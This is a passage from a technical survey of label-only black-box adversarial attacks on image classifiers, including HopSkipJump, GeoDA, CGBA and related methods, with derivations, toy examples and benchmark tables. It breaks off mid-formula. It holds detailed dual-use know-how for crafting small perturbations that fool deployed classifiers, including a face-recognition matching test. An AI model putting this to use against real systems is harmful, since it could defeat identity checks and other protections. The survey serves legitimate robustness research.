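On face recognition, the Evolutionary Attack's changes after 5,000 queries are reportedly about 30 times smaller in squared size than those of the next best method, the attack by Cheng and colleagues. In length, they are between five and six times smaller. The advantage over the Boundary Attack narrows as the number of queries grows. In one of the face tests, the attacker tries to stop a model called SphereFace from matching two photographs of the same person. After 5,000 queries, the average change is 2.4 levels for the Evolutionary Attack and 25 for the Boundary Attack. After 100,000 queries, it is 0.9 and 1.1.

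The learned variances contribute little by themselves. In the same test with 10,000 queries, a version without the variances, the coordinate selection or the smaller grid reached 4.1 levels, compared with 6.7 for the Boundary Attack. Learning the variances reduced this to 4.0, and selecting coordinates by their variance reduced it to 3.3. The full attack, which also uses the smaller grid, reached 1.5. Most of the improvement from 4.1 to 1.5 therefore comes from searching fewer coordinates.

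A variance also has no sign. It can record that changing b is useful, but not whether b should go up or down. In Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, the attack, AHA for short, shifts the mean m of the noise instead. After every query with noise η, it updates the mean:

m ← 0.99m + 0.01η if the query succeeded, and m ← 0.99m − 0.01η if it failed.

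In the toy example, a successful step up and a failed step down both shift the mean up, so the next step is more likely to go in the useful direction. This assumes the boundary is flat enough that old answers still hold at the new point, and the factor of 0.99 gradually reduces their influence.

Failed queries are worth using because they are common. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of queries succeed. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 7.47 when AHA learned only from successes, 6.95 when it learned only from failures and 6.20 when it learned from both.

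AHA also adjusts the inward step by comparing how much closer each query brings the input to the original image with how much closer the step should have brought it. The usual rules only count successes. When AHA used the Evolutionary Attack's one-fifth rule instead, its mean perturbation size on ResNet-50 was 6.64, so the new rule reduces the mean by a further 7% or so.

Li and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. On ResNet-50, the mean ℓ2 size of the changes was 13.2 for the Biased Boundary Attack without its surrogate, 8.2 for the Evolutionary Attack and 6.2 for AHA. AHA's figure is equivalent to about 4 levels per pixel value. The Biased Boundary Attack did well early on, but AHA overtook it after about 10,000 queries. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that AHA's changes are at least 24.3% smaller on average than those of other methods. This holds against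 every attack in the comparison except SurFree, which uses the geometry of the boundary. AHA's changes were only 9% smaller than SurFree's on VGG-16 and 22% smaller on Inception-v3.

AHA also draws its noise on a smaller grid, with a sixteenth of the original coordinates. Without this grid, AHA's mean perturbation size on ResNet-50 rises from 6.2 to 10.8, worse than the Evolutionary Attack's 8.2 with its own reduced grid.

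## HopSkipJump: estimating the direction of the boundary from labels

Random-walk attacks gain little or no information from each step. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, instead uses a batch of queries at a point on the decision boundary to estimate the boundary normal, then takes one long step in that direction. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), from about the same time, also estimates the normal from labels alone. Newer attacks still use this kind of estimate. For example, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies it in a compressed representation of the image instead of to the pixels.

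### Averaging the probes

Suppose the attacker has used binary search to reach a point x′ on the boundary. The attacker then draws a random direction u of length 1 and sends a query, called a probe, at x′ + δu, where δ is a small distance. The boundary is almost flat over a short distance, so the probe succeeds if u points to the side where the attack succeeds and fails otherwise.

The attacker keeps the direction of every successful probe and reverses the direction of every failed one, so that all of them point to the successful side. They also point sideways, some one way and some another. In a large average the sideways parts cancel, and only the part along the boundary normal remains. With B probes, the estimate is

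(1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + δu_b) u_b,

where the sum runs over the probes b = 1 to B. Only the direction of the result matters, so the attacker rescales it to length 1.

In the toy example, binary search led to a boundary point near (3.33, 0). The attacker probes in both directions along each axis with δ = 0.1. Raising a or b gives blue, and lowering either gives red. Reversing the two directions that gave red leaves (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) twice, and their average, rescaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). After four queries, this estimate is 8 degrees from the true normal, (0.6, 0.8), a cosine of 0.99. Axis probes alone cannot improve it, because they give the same estimate for any two positive weights. Random probes in many directions remove this error.

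Ilyas and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per gradient estimate because they first turned the labels into a proxy score. HopSkipJump uses each label directly, and its first estimate takes 100 queries. Its average points, in expectation, along the gradient of a similar proxy score, which is the share of successes among points spread evenly through a ball of radius δ. The attacker therefore never has to measure that score.

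### How long a probe should be

If the boundary curves, a long probe can land on the wrong side of it even though u points the right way. Theorem 2 in the paper by Chen and colleagues limits the resulting error. Let M be the margin, which is zero on the boundary, and let L be a limit on how fast its gradient ∇M can change from one point to another. For a point x′ exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

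1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇M(x′)‖²),

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖∇M(x′)‖ is the length of the gradient. If M is linear, L is zero and the expected estimate points exactly along the normal. Otherwise the error disappears as δ approaches zero.

The number of coordinates, d, affects the bound in two ways. A random u has a component of only about 1/√d along the normal, so a little curvature can flip the label, and the share of probes at risk grows in proportion to δ√d. The useful signal from each correct probe is also only about 1/√d. The ratio of possible error to useful signal is therefore proportional to δd, and the bound contains the square of this ratio. To keep the error constant, the attacker has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/d.

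*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reduced the constant 9/8 to 1/2 and extended the result to points near the boundary but not exactly on it. It also gave the first bound that depends on the number of probes, although for a 224 × 224 colour image the bound guarantees nothing without tens of billions of probes.

Very short probes fail because binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. In the toy example it ended at (3.340, 0), about 0.004 inside the blue region. With δ = 0.001, all four axis probes return blue and their directions cancel to zero. More coordinates make this worse, since a typical probe moves only δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. So δ has to be at least about √d times the distance to the boundary that remains after the binary search.

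Chen and colleagues solve both problems with a more precise binary search. The search stops at a tolerance of D/d^(3/2), where D is the ℓ2 distance between the original and the input at the start of the search. They set δ to √d times this tolerance, or D/d. The extra precision takes only a few more queries. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, they varied δ from 1/100 to 100 times the recommended size, and the recommended size gave the highest cosine on average.

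These probes are very short. For a 224 × 224 colour image at a distance of 10, δ is about 0.00007, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.00004 of a level. Rounding to whole levels would erase the probes, so an attacker who uses these settings needs a model that accepts fractional pixel values.

### Subtracting the mean answer

Because the binary search stops just inside the successful region, more than half of the probes usually succeed. Suppose 90 out of 100 do. The mean of φ, written φ̄, is then 0.8. In the plain average, the 90 successes all have full weight, although a success was likely in almost any direction and so provides little information. Chen and colleagues subtract the mean:

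(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x′ + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

A success now has a weight of 0.2 and a failure −1.8. The expected direction stays the same, because random directions average to zero, but the random error shrinks. Its variance depends on the sum of the squared weights, which falls from 100 to 36. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the variance whenever the mean answer differs from zero by at least the order of 1/√B. In their tests it helped most when δ was badly chosen and the answers were very uneven.

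### One full iteration

HopSkipJump repeats the following steps, with t counting the iterations:

1. Move the current successful input towards the original by binary search, and stop just inside the boundary. Call the result x′ and its distance from the original D.
2. Send 100√t probes around x′ and compute the estimated normal v, a direction of length 1.
3. Query x′ + ξv with a step size ξ of D/√t. If φ = −1, halve ξ and try again until the step succeeds.

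The next iteration begins with another binary search, which brings the input back to the boundary at a new place.

In the toy example, the first iteration starts from (3.34, 0) with v = (0.71, 0.71) and ξ = 3.34. The step leads to (5.70, 2.36), where the hidden sum is 26.6 and the label is blue. This point is 6.17 from the original, almost twice as far as before, but deep enough inside the blue region that the attacker can move far back towards (0, 0) before the label changes. The binary search ends near (2.15, 0.89), at a distance of 2.32. A second iteration, with a step size of D/√2, reduces the distance to 2.15, compared with the shortest possible distance of 2.

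Estimates are much worse for large images. *QEBA* (2020) shows that the expected cosine with the true normal grows with the square root of B/d. With 100 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image, the cosine is only about 0.02. Such an estimate is nearly perpendicular to the normal, but it can still help a great deal early in the attack. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current change is 100 times as long as the shortest one. A step as long as the current change moves the input 0.02 × 100 = 2 times the shortest distance along the normal, so the input is now three times as far from the original in that direction as the boundary is. The step also makes the change about 41% longer. Moving straight back towards the original until the input reaches the boundary divides that length by three, which leaves 1.41/3, or 47%, of the original change.

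The same step would be harmful later. If the change is only twice as long as the shortest one, the move along the normal is 0.04 times the shortest distance, and the change ends up 36% longer than before. The halving rule does not prevent this, because it checks only the label, not the distance. The attack therefore needs shorter steps and better estimates as it goes on. By the fiftieth iteration, the step is a seventh of the current distance and the attacker sends 707 probes. Chen and colleagues compared several step-size rules on CIFAR-10 and found that D/√t worked best and constant step sizes did poorly. Trying many sizes in each iteration used extra queries at first and ended up about as fast.

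For ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker replaces each coordinate of the estimated normal with its sign, so the step changes every coordinate by the same amount. The attacker then returns to the boundary using the ℓ∞ form of binary search, which lowers a cap on the change to each coordinate. From (3.34, 0) in the toy example, the signs are (1, 1) and the step leads to (6.68, 3.34). Lowering the cap then brings the attacker to about (1.43, 1.43), the best point under ℓ∞, in a single iteration. The search needs a finer tolerance than for ℓ2, d^(−2) times the starting distance, and so takes 35 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image.

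### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the same paper concerns an idealised ℓ2 version of the attack, in which the attacker knows the true gradient at every step and returns exactly to the boundary. If the margin is smooth and its gradient does not vanish, the angle between the boundary and the line from the original input to the current one approaches a right angle. A boundary point where the two meet at a right angle is called stationary because, to first order, small moves along the boundary no longer shorten the change to the input.

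The nearest boundary point is stationary, but so is any point that is closer than its neighbours. A boundary with several bulges towards the original can have a stationary point on each. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the attack finds the smallest change, or even a small one. It also does not cover estimated gradients, the only kind a label-only attacker has. The proof requires step sizes of D/t^q with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, but the attack uses q = 1/2.

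### Queries and distances

Almost all the queries go into estimating the normal. For a 224 × 224 colour image, each binary search takes about 26 queries and each step takes at least one more. The estimate uses 100 probes in the first iteration, 200 in the fourth and 500 in the twenty-fifth. An attacker gets through about 5 iterations with 1,000 queries, 16 with 5,000, 42 with 20,000 and 50 with 25,000. The binary searches account for about 5% of those 25,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls HopSkipJump a canonical method but criticises attacks of this type for the large number of queries their estimates require.

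Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and the attack by Cheng and colleagues on 100 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They ran the older attacks with their authors' suggested settings. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the change on ResNet models.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
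| ImageNet, untargeted | Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Cheng and colleagues | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Cheng and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
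| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Cheng and colleagues | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

In three of the four tests in the table, HopSkipJump's relative advantage over the Boundary Attack is largest after 5,000 queries. In the untargeted ImageNet test, HopSkipJump's changes measure 6.4 levels per pixel value after 1,000 queries, 1.5 after 5,000 and 0.6 after 20,000, compared with 24, 21 and 1.8 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump's changes are thus about a quarter, a fourteenth and a third as long. In the fourth test, targeted ImageNet, the advantage keeps growing with the number of queries, and after 20,000 HopSkipJump's changes are about a quarter as long as the Boundary Attack's.

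HopSkipJump also makes much smaller changes than the Boundary Attack under ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel value. After 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ distance is 0.017 for HopSkipJump (about 4 levels on a 0–255 scale) and 0.234 for the Boundary Attack (about 60 levels). The Boundary Attack is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it measures its steps in ℓ2.

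HopSkipJump is still far from the smallest possible change on ImageNet after 20,000 queries. Its median of 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that Brendel and colleagues reached on a ResNet-50 with around 1.2 million queries. Chen and colleagues report that the attack has not converged even after 25,000 queries, and that its untargeted version matches the Carlini–Wagner attack's average of 0.96 on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000. But the Carlini–Wagner figure is for targeted attacks, which are harder, so this comparison favours HopSkipJump. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is fairer because both attacks are targeted, and HopSkipJump needs 5,000 to 10,000 queries there to reach distances similar to Carlini–Wagner's 0.33.

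HopSkipJump also relies on the model always giving the same label for the same input. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to models whose labels vary at random.

### Why targeted attacks take more queries

After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median targeted change is 10.95, or 7 levels per pixel value, which is 13 times the median untargeted change. Any input that succeeds in a targeted attack also succeeds in an untargeted one, but not vice versa, so the nearest point of the chosen class is at least as far away as the nearest misclassified point, and usually further.

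This gap is wider when there are more classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. After 1,000 queries against ResNet models, the median targeted change is 4.5 times the untargeted one on CIFAR-10 and 31 times on CIFAR-100. With more classes, some wrong class is likely to be near the original image, while the chosen class may be far away. After 20,000 queries the ratios fall to 1.6 and 4.8, so much of the early difference comes from the number of queries the attack needs to find a small change.

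The starting point also makes a targeted attack harder, because the attack begins with a different photograph. Chen and colleagues warn that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may lead the attack to a poor local minimum, where every small move along the boundary makes the change larger.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) studied this problem on CIFAR-10 in *RamBoAttack*. In one hard case, where the attacker wanted the model to classify a car as a dog, attacks that estimate directions stopped making progress even with 100,000 queries. The results also depended on which dog photograph the attack started from, and no photograph was best for every attack. Of two they compared for one car, one worked better for the Boundary Attack and the other for HopSkipJump. An attacker therefore has no reliable way to choose a good starting image beforehand.

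Vo and colleagues also built a two-dimensional classifier with a wavy boundary and ran three attacks on it 100,000 times each from the same starting point. HopSkipJump found the nearest boundary point in 2.5% of runs. The Boundary Attack never found it, and neither did Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary. The case was designed to be difficult, and all three attacks could find the nearest point from other starting points. The starting point can also matter on real images. *BOSH* (2019) reports that Sign-OPT's final changes to one MNIST image ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 in ℓ2 size, depending on the starting direction.

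To escape local minima, RamBoAttack switches methods when steps along the estimated normal stop helping. It picks small square blocks of pixels at random, moves their values towards the original, and keeps the move if the model still returns the target class. Changing only part of the image at a time can get it past points where the estimated steps fail. It then returns to estimating directions for the final improvements. Vo and colleagues counted how many CIFAR-10 pairs of original and starting image still had an ℓ2 change above a given limit after 50,000 queries. For limits between 0.9 and 1.1, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many such pairs as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT.

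## Attacks that use the geometry of the boundary

HopSkipJump treats the decision boundary as flat only over the tiny length of a probe. Several later attacks assume that the boundary is nearly flat all the way from the current boundary point to the boundary point nearest the original input. If it is, the attacker can use basic geometry to work out where to look for that nearest point.

### How flat the boundary is

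*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which the boundaries of deep image classifiers had low mean curvature near natural images. Mean curvature averages the bending over all directions along the boundary, so it can be low even if the boundary bends sharply in a few of them. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes such a boundary, flat in most directions and curved in very few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who worked on the earlier experiments, also co-wrote two of the attacks that rely on the results.

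In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) remeasured the curvature on CIFAR-10 networks, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. For 50 test images, they searched for directions in which the boundary is especially close and compared its curvature there with its curvature in random directions. The boundary bent much more in the close directions. It is therefore fairly flat in random directions, but an attack moves mostly towards nearby parts of the boundary, where the assumption of flatness is weaker.

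How much a bend in the boundary matters also depends on how far away the attacker is. A boundary that curves like a sphere of radius 10 looks almost flat from a distance of 1, but not from a distance of 20. Rahmati and colleagues prove that their attack converges to the smallest ℓ2 change if the radius of curvature is larger than the shortest distance to the boundary. The proof assumes exact normals, which would take unlimited queries to obtain.

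### The nearest point lies on a circle

Let O be the original and P the current boundary point. The attacker chooses any plane through O and P. A flat boundary cuts this plane in a straight line through P, and the point on the line nearest to O, Q, is where a perpendicular from O meets it. Angle OQP is therefore a right angle, so by Thales' theorem Q lies on the circle in this plane whose diameter is OP, whatever the slope of the line.

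In the toy example, the circle through (0, 0) and (3.33, 0) has its centre at (1.67, 0). It meets the boundary 3a + 4b = 10 at (3.33, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). The second point is the nearest boundary point to (0, 0), at a distance of 2.

The attacker can find this point without knowing the slope. A point on the circle whose direction from O differs from that of P by an angle ψ is D cos ψ away from O. At ψ = 0 the point is P, where φ = +1, and as ψ approaches 90 degrees the point approaches O, where φ = −1. Binary search over ψ therefore finds a point where the circle crosses the boundary. In the toy example, 45 degrees gives (1.67, 1.67), which is blue, and 67.5 degrees gives (0.49, 1.18), which is red. The search converges on 53.1 degrees, where the distance is 3.33 × 0.6 = 2. The lower half of the circle is red throughout, so an attacker who starts there has to switch to the upper half.

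With more than two coordinates, the result depends on the plane. Let c be the cosine of the angle between OP and the boundary normal, and let s be the component of the normal along the plane's second direction, which is perpendicular to OP. The distance to the nearest boundary point in the plane is

D · c / √(c² + s²).

If the plane contains the normal, this is the shortest distance overall. If s is zero, the attacker gains nothing. On a 224 × 224 colour image, s is typically at most about 0.0026 for a random second direction. When the current change is 100 times as long as necessary, searching such a plane shortens it by about 3%. A second direction estimated from 100 HopSkipJump probes has an s of about 0.02 and shortens the same change by more than half.

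### Following one normal from the original

On a flat boundary, the normal is the same everywhere, so an attacker who knows it can go back to the original and move along it. qFool, the attack in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, does this in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the original until the label changes, then use binary search to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal there from labels, as HopSkipJump does.
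3. Search from the original along the estimated normal until the label changes.

The new boundary point becomes the starting point for the next round. In the toy example, four axis probes at (3.33, 0) gave the estimate (0.71, 0.71). Moving in that direction from (0, 0) reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.02, compared with 2.32 after HopSkipJump's first iteration.

qFool decides as it goes how many probes to use in each round. It adds probes in small batches for as long as they shorten the change enough to justify their number, then moves on. In tests on 250 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries each, it never used more than four rounds and made most of its queries in the last. In a comparison on 50 images, its typical change to a ResNet-50's input was 2.6 levels per pixel value after about 10,000 queries, against 8.6 for the Boundary Attack. Restricting the probes to smooth, low-frequency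 patterns reduced this to 1.6.

GeoDA, the attack by Rahmati and colleagues, uses the same basic steps but calculates in advance how to divide the queries among iterations. If each iteration multiplies the excess over the shortest distance by a factor λ below 1, it also shrinks the errors left by earlier estimates, so accuracy matters most at the end. The best split gives each iteration λ^(−2/3) times as many probes as the one before. Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trials on ten images, so the number of probes grows by 41% per iteration. An attacker with 20,000 queries makes 70 probes in the first iteration and about 5,900 in the fourteenth and last.

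On a ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images, GeoDA with probes in all the coordinates had a median ℓ2 change of 11.76 after 1,000 queries, 3.35 after 5,000 and 1.06 after 20,000, compared with 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85 for HopSkipJump. Low-frequency probes reduced GeoDA's median to 8.16 after 1,000 queries, but only to 1.01 after 20,000.

Once the attacker has a normal, the flat model also gives the best change for other measures of size. For ℓ∞, GeoDA follows the signs of the normal's coordinates, as HopSkipJump does. To change as few pixel values as possible, it picks the largest coordinates of the normal and pushes the corresponding pixel values to the ends of their range. With 10,000 queries, this method fooled the ResNet-50 on 91% of the images, with a median of 2.4% of the pixel values changed. A white-box attack fooled the network on all of the images by changing 0.23% of the pixel values.

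Even on a perfectly flat boundary, following the estimated normal from the original image discards the direction the attacker has already found, so the length of the new change depends entirely on the latest estimate. With 5,900 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.16 with the true normal, so the change is still about six times as long as necessary.

Worse, if the boundary is curved, the line from the original may never cross it. Suppose the label is blue only where b exceeds a²/2 + 2. The boundary is then a parabola, and its nearest point to the original, at (0, 0), is (0, 2). An attacker at the boundary point (1, 2.5) finds a normal that points up and to the left at 45 degrees. The line from (0, 0) in that direction never enters the blue region, so searching along it cannot succeed.

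### Tangent points and random planes

The Tangent Attack, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the current direction and turns it as far as a step of fixed length allows. The attacker imagines a hemisphere centred on the current boundary point, with the step length as its radius, and finds the point where a line from the original just touches it. A radius meets a tangent at a right angle, so this tangent point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. The attacker then moves from the tangent point straight towards the original until reaching the boundary.

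In the toy example, a step of 1.67 from (3.33, 0) leads to the tangent point (2.5, 1.44), and the search back toward the original ends at a distance of 2.17 from it. After a HopSkipJump step of the same length along the true normal, the search ends at a distance of 2.47.

The Tangent Attack's advantage over HopSkipJump mostly disappears on large images. The estimated normal is then nearly perpendicular to the current direction, and the two attacks turn that direction by similar angles. A perpendicular step of a third of the current distance turns it by 18.4 degrees with HopSkipJump and 19.5 degrees with the Tangent Attack. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) measured almost no difference in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50. After 5,000 queries, the median ℓ2 change was 3.77 for a generalised Tangent Attack and 3.76 for HopSkipJump.

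SurFree, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, uses no queries to estimate normals. The attacker picks a random second direction, tries points on the circle in the resulting plane, and moves on to another plane if none of them succeeds. Each iteration takes fewer queries, but the planes are much less useful. If the boundary is flat and the change is at least twice as long as necessary, an estimate from 100 probes makes as much progress as roughly 50 or 60 random planes. Each plane takes at least a query or two, and more if the attacker locates precisely where the circle crosses the boundary.

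*Triangle Attack* (2021) also avoids estimating normals, and its points need not lie on the circle. The original, the current input and the candidate form a triangle. If the angle at the current input is β and the angle at the candidate is γ, the law of sines puts the candidate at a distance of

D · sin β / sin γ

from the original. The candidate is closer than the current input whenever β is smaller than γ. The circle is the special case in which γ is 90 degrees, and a larger γ gives a point inside it, which is closer to the original in the same direction but less likely to succeed. Xu and colleagues note that the attack also does without a return to the boundary between steps and works with low-frequency patterns.

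In the test by Reza and colleagues, the Triangle Attack had the smallest median change of the older attacks after 1,000 queries, at 6.26. It then almost stopped improving, and after 20,000 queries its median of 4.73 was the largest.

### Searching the semicircle

CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, combines an estimated normal with the circle. The normal and the current direction define the plane, and the attacker searches the half of the circle on the normal's side. The first trial is at ψ = 45 degrees. If it succeeds, the attacker tries 67.5 degrees, then 78.75, halving the gap to 90 degrees each time, until a trial fails. Binary search between the last success and the failure then finds the new boundary point.

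The semicircle starts at the current point, where the attack succeeds, and ends at the original, where it fails, so it must cross the boundary however the boundary curves. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current point, so even a bad estimate cannot make the change longer. A HopSkipJump step can make it longer. In the example where such a step made the change 36% longer, searching the semicircle would make it about 0.05% shorter.

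Reza and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per model. The table gives median ℓ2 changes for a ResNet-50, along with the part of the image space each attack searched.

| Attack | Search space | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | All coordinates | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Tangent Attack | All coordinates | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| GeoDA | Lowest 1/27 of frequencies | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
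| Triangle Attack | Low frequencies | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | Lowest 1/4 of frequencies | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | Lowest 1/16 of frequencies | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

GeoDA does worse here after 20,000 queries than in its original test, where it reached 1.01 with low-frequency probes, although Rahmati worked on both studies. CGBA's lead over HopSkipJump comes partly from searching fewer coordinates. On CIFAR-10, where every attack searched the full space, CGBA's median against one network was 0.409 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.531 for HopSkipJump, and 0.135 after 20,000, compared with 0.140. The semicircle thus gives the attacker a faster start on these small images but almost the same final result.

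GeoDA's median on the same network was 1.116 after 20,000 queries. On images this small, estimation error should make its changes only about a third larger, so most of the gap must come from curvature or from settings that don't suit the full space.

When CGBA and SurFree both searched the lowest quarter of frequencies on 100 ImageNet images, CGBA's median was 7.02 after 1,000 queries and 0.96 after 10,000, against 8.44 and 1.58 for SurFree. This supports the view of Reza and colleagues that estimating normals is worth the queries. Their results also include an exception to their claim that CGBA is better in every reduced space they tried. With just over half of the frequencies, SurFree was ahead after 1,000 queries, at 8.93 to 10.49, because estimates of the normal are less accurate when there are more coordinates. CGBA had overtaken it by 2,500 queries.

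Adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, pushes the boundary further from the images. Paiton and colleagues found that it also flattens the boundary, which suits attacks of this kind. In a test on 200 images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, untargeted CGBA again made smaller changes than the older attacks.

### Curved boundaries in targeted attacks

A targeted attack usually starts far from the original, in the region of one class among many, so treating the boundary as flat is less accurate. qFool's targeted version therefore replaces the long search along the normal with a small step from the current boundary point into the target class, and then moves back towards the original, much like HopSkipJump. The Boundary Attack had caught up with targeted qFool by 100,000 queries. The tests by Reza and colleagues include no targeted version of GeoDA,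 SurFree or the Triangle Attack.

Reza and colleagues traced the boundary in the plane spanned by the current direction and the estimated normal, for five untargeted attacks and five targeted ones. The untargeted boundaries were nearly straight, while the targeted ones curved strongly around a narrow region of the target class. Ten examples is a small sample, but the attacks' results fit the same pattern.

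CGBA still finds a crossing when the successful region is narrow, but it may pass the best direction on the way. In the example with the parabola, the semicircle from (1, 2.5) leads past the nearest point and ends at (−0.52, 2.13), 2.19 from the original. CGBA-H, the version for curved boundaries, turns less. It first tries the point on the semicircle whose direction is midway between the current direction and the estimated normal, and keeps halving the angle until a trial succeeds. It then moves straight towards the original. From the same start, it ends at a distance of 2.14. On the toy classifier's straight boundary, CGBA does better. With the true normal, it reaches a distance of 2, while CGBA-H stops at 2.24.

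CGBA-H's first trial point lies in the same direction from the original as the end of a HopSkipJump step whose length equals the current distance, but it is half as far away. This makes it less likely to overshoot a narrow region.

On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images, the median targeted changes to a ResNet-50's inputs were as follows.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
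| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

CGBA starts out worse than HopSkipJump and later overtakes it. Reza and colleagues attribute this to the boundary looking flatter from the original image as the attack gets closer, which agrees with the condition in the GeoDA proof. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and much wider target regions, CGBA-H was clearly ahead of CGBA after 1,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, however, the medians of all three attacks were within about 2% of each other on one of the two networks.

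A better starting point also helps. With one random image of the target class, the first boundary point was at a distance of about 85 from the original image. Trying 50 such images and keeping the best direction reduced this distance by more than 30 and took around 110 extra queries.

### Using the target image before the boundary

An attacker with only a few hundred queries may spend most of them estimating normals far from the original, where even a good estimate soon becomes inaccurate. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, present TEA, an attack that doesn't use the boundary's geometry at this stage. It starts from an image of the target class and blends it towards the original, mostly preserving the target image's edges because classifiers rely heavily on edges and shapes.

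TEA finds the edges with a standard filter and blurs them into a mask M, whose values are near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. In simplified form, each update is

x′ ← x′ + α (x − x′)(1 − M),

where x is the original, x′ the current image and α the step size, and the multiplication is separate for each pixel. The attacker lengthens the step by 10% after each success. Once a step fails, the attack applies similar updates to random square patches, with smaller changes near the borders so that the patches create no new edges. After 25 consecutive failures, CGBA-H takes over.

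On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images and four networks, TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest. Most of the benefit comes early. On a ResNet-50, the median change after 1,000 queries was 41.1 for TEA followed by CGBA-H, 52.1 for AHA and 58.8 for CGBA-H alone. After 5,000 queries, TEA followed by CGBA-H was almost level with AHA, at 18.3 and 18.4. After 20,000, it reached 4.01, compared with 4.19 for CGBA-H alone. The comparison with HopSkipJump is unreliable, because HopSkipJump's median change was still about 80 after 20,000 queries, ten times what Reza and colleagues measured on the same kind of network.

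The changes in the early images are also conspicuous. An ℓ2 change of 41.1 averages 27 levels per pixel value, so Swaminathan and Akgün treat TEA's output as a starting point for further refinement. TEA's blending step does not use the boundary's shape, so it avoids the problem of curvature, but it stops making progress once the target region becomes narrow.

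## Searching for the shortest direction as a continuous problem

The geometric attacks work best where the decision boundary is nearly flat. OPT, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, makes no such assumption, and it searches over directions instead of inputs. Every direction θ from the original x has a boundary distance g(θ), and the attacker's task becomes

minimise g(θ) over all directions θ.

The adversarial example is the point at distance g(θ) from x in the best direction. Minimising the size of the change directly would lead to the same point. The advantage of searching over directions is that g(θ) usually varies gradually as the direction turns, while the label stays the same until it suddenly flips.

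### Why the distance varies gradually

In the toy example, let ω be the angle between the direction and the a-axis, so that θ = (cos ω, sin ω). The boundary distance is then

g = 10 / (3 cos ω + 4 sin ω)

wherever the bottom of the fraction is positive. It is 3.33 at 0 degrees and 2.17 at 30 degrees. The lowest value is 2, at 53.1 degrees, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The distance then rises to 2.5 at 90 degrees and 36.6 at 140 degrees. At 143.1 degrees the ray runs parallel to the boundary, and g is infinite. Between the two parallel directions there are no jumps, because a slightly different ray crosses the boundary at a slightly different place.

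The slope of g is closely related to the boundary normal. If θ has length 1 and n is the normal, pointing to the successful side, the gradient is

∇g(θ) = −g(θ) · n⊥ / (n·θ),

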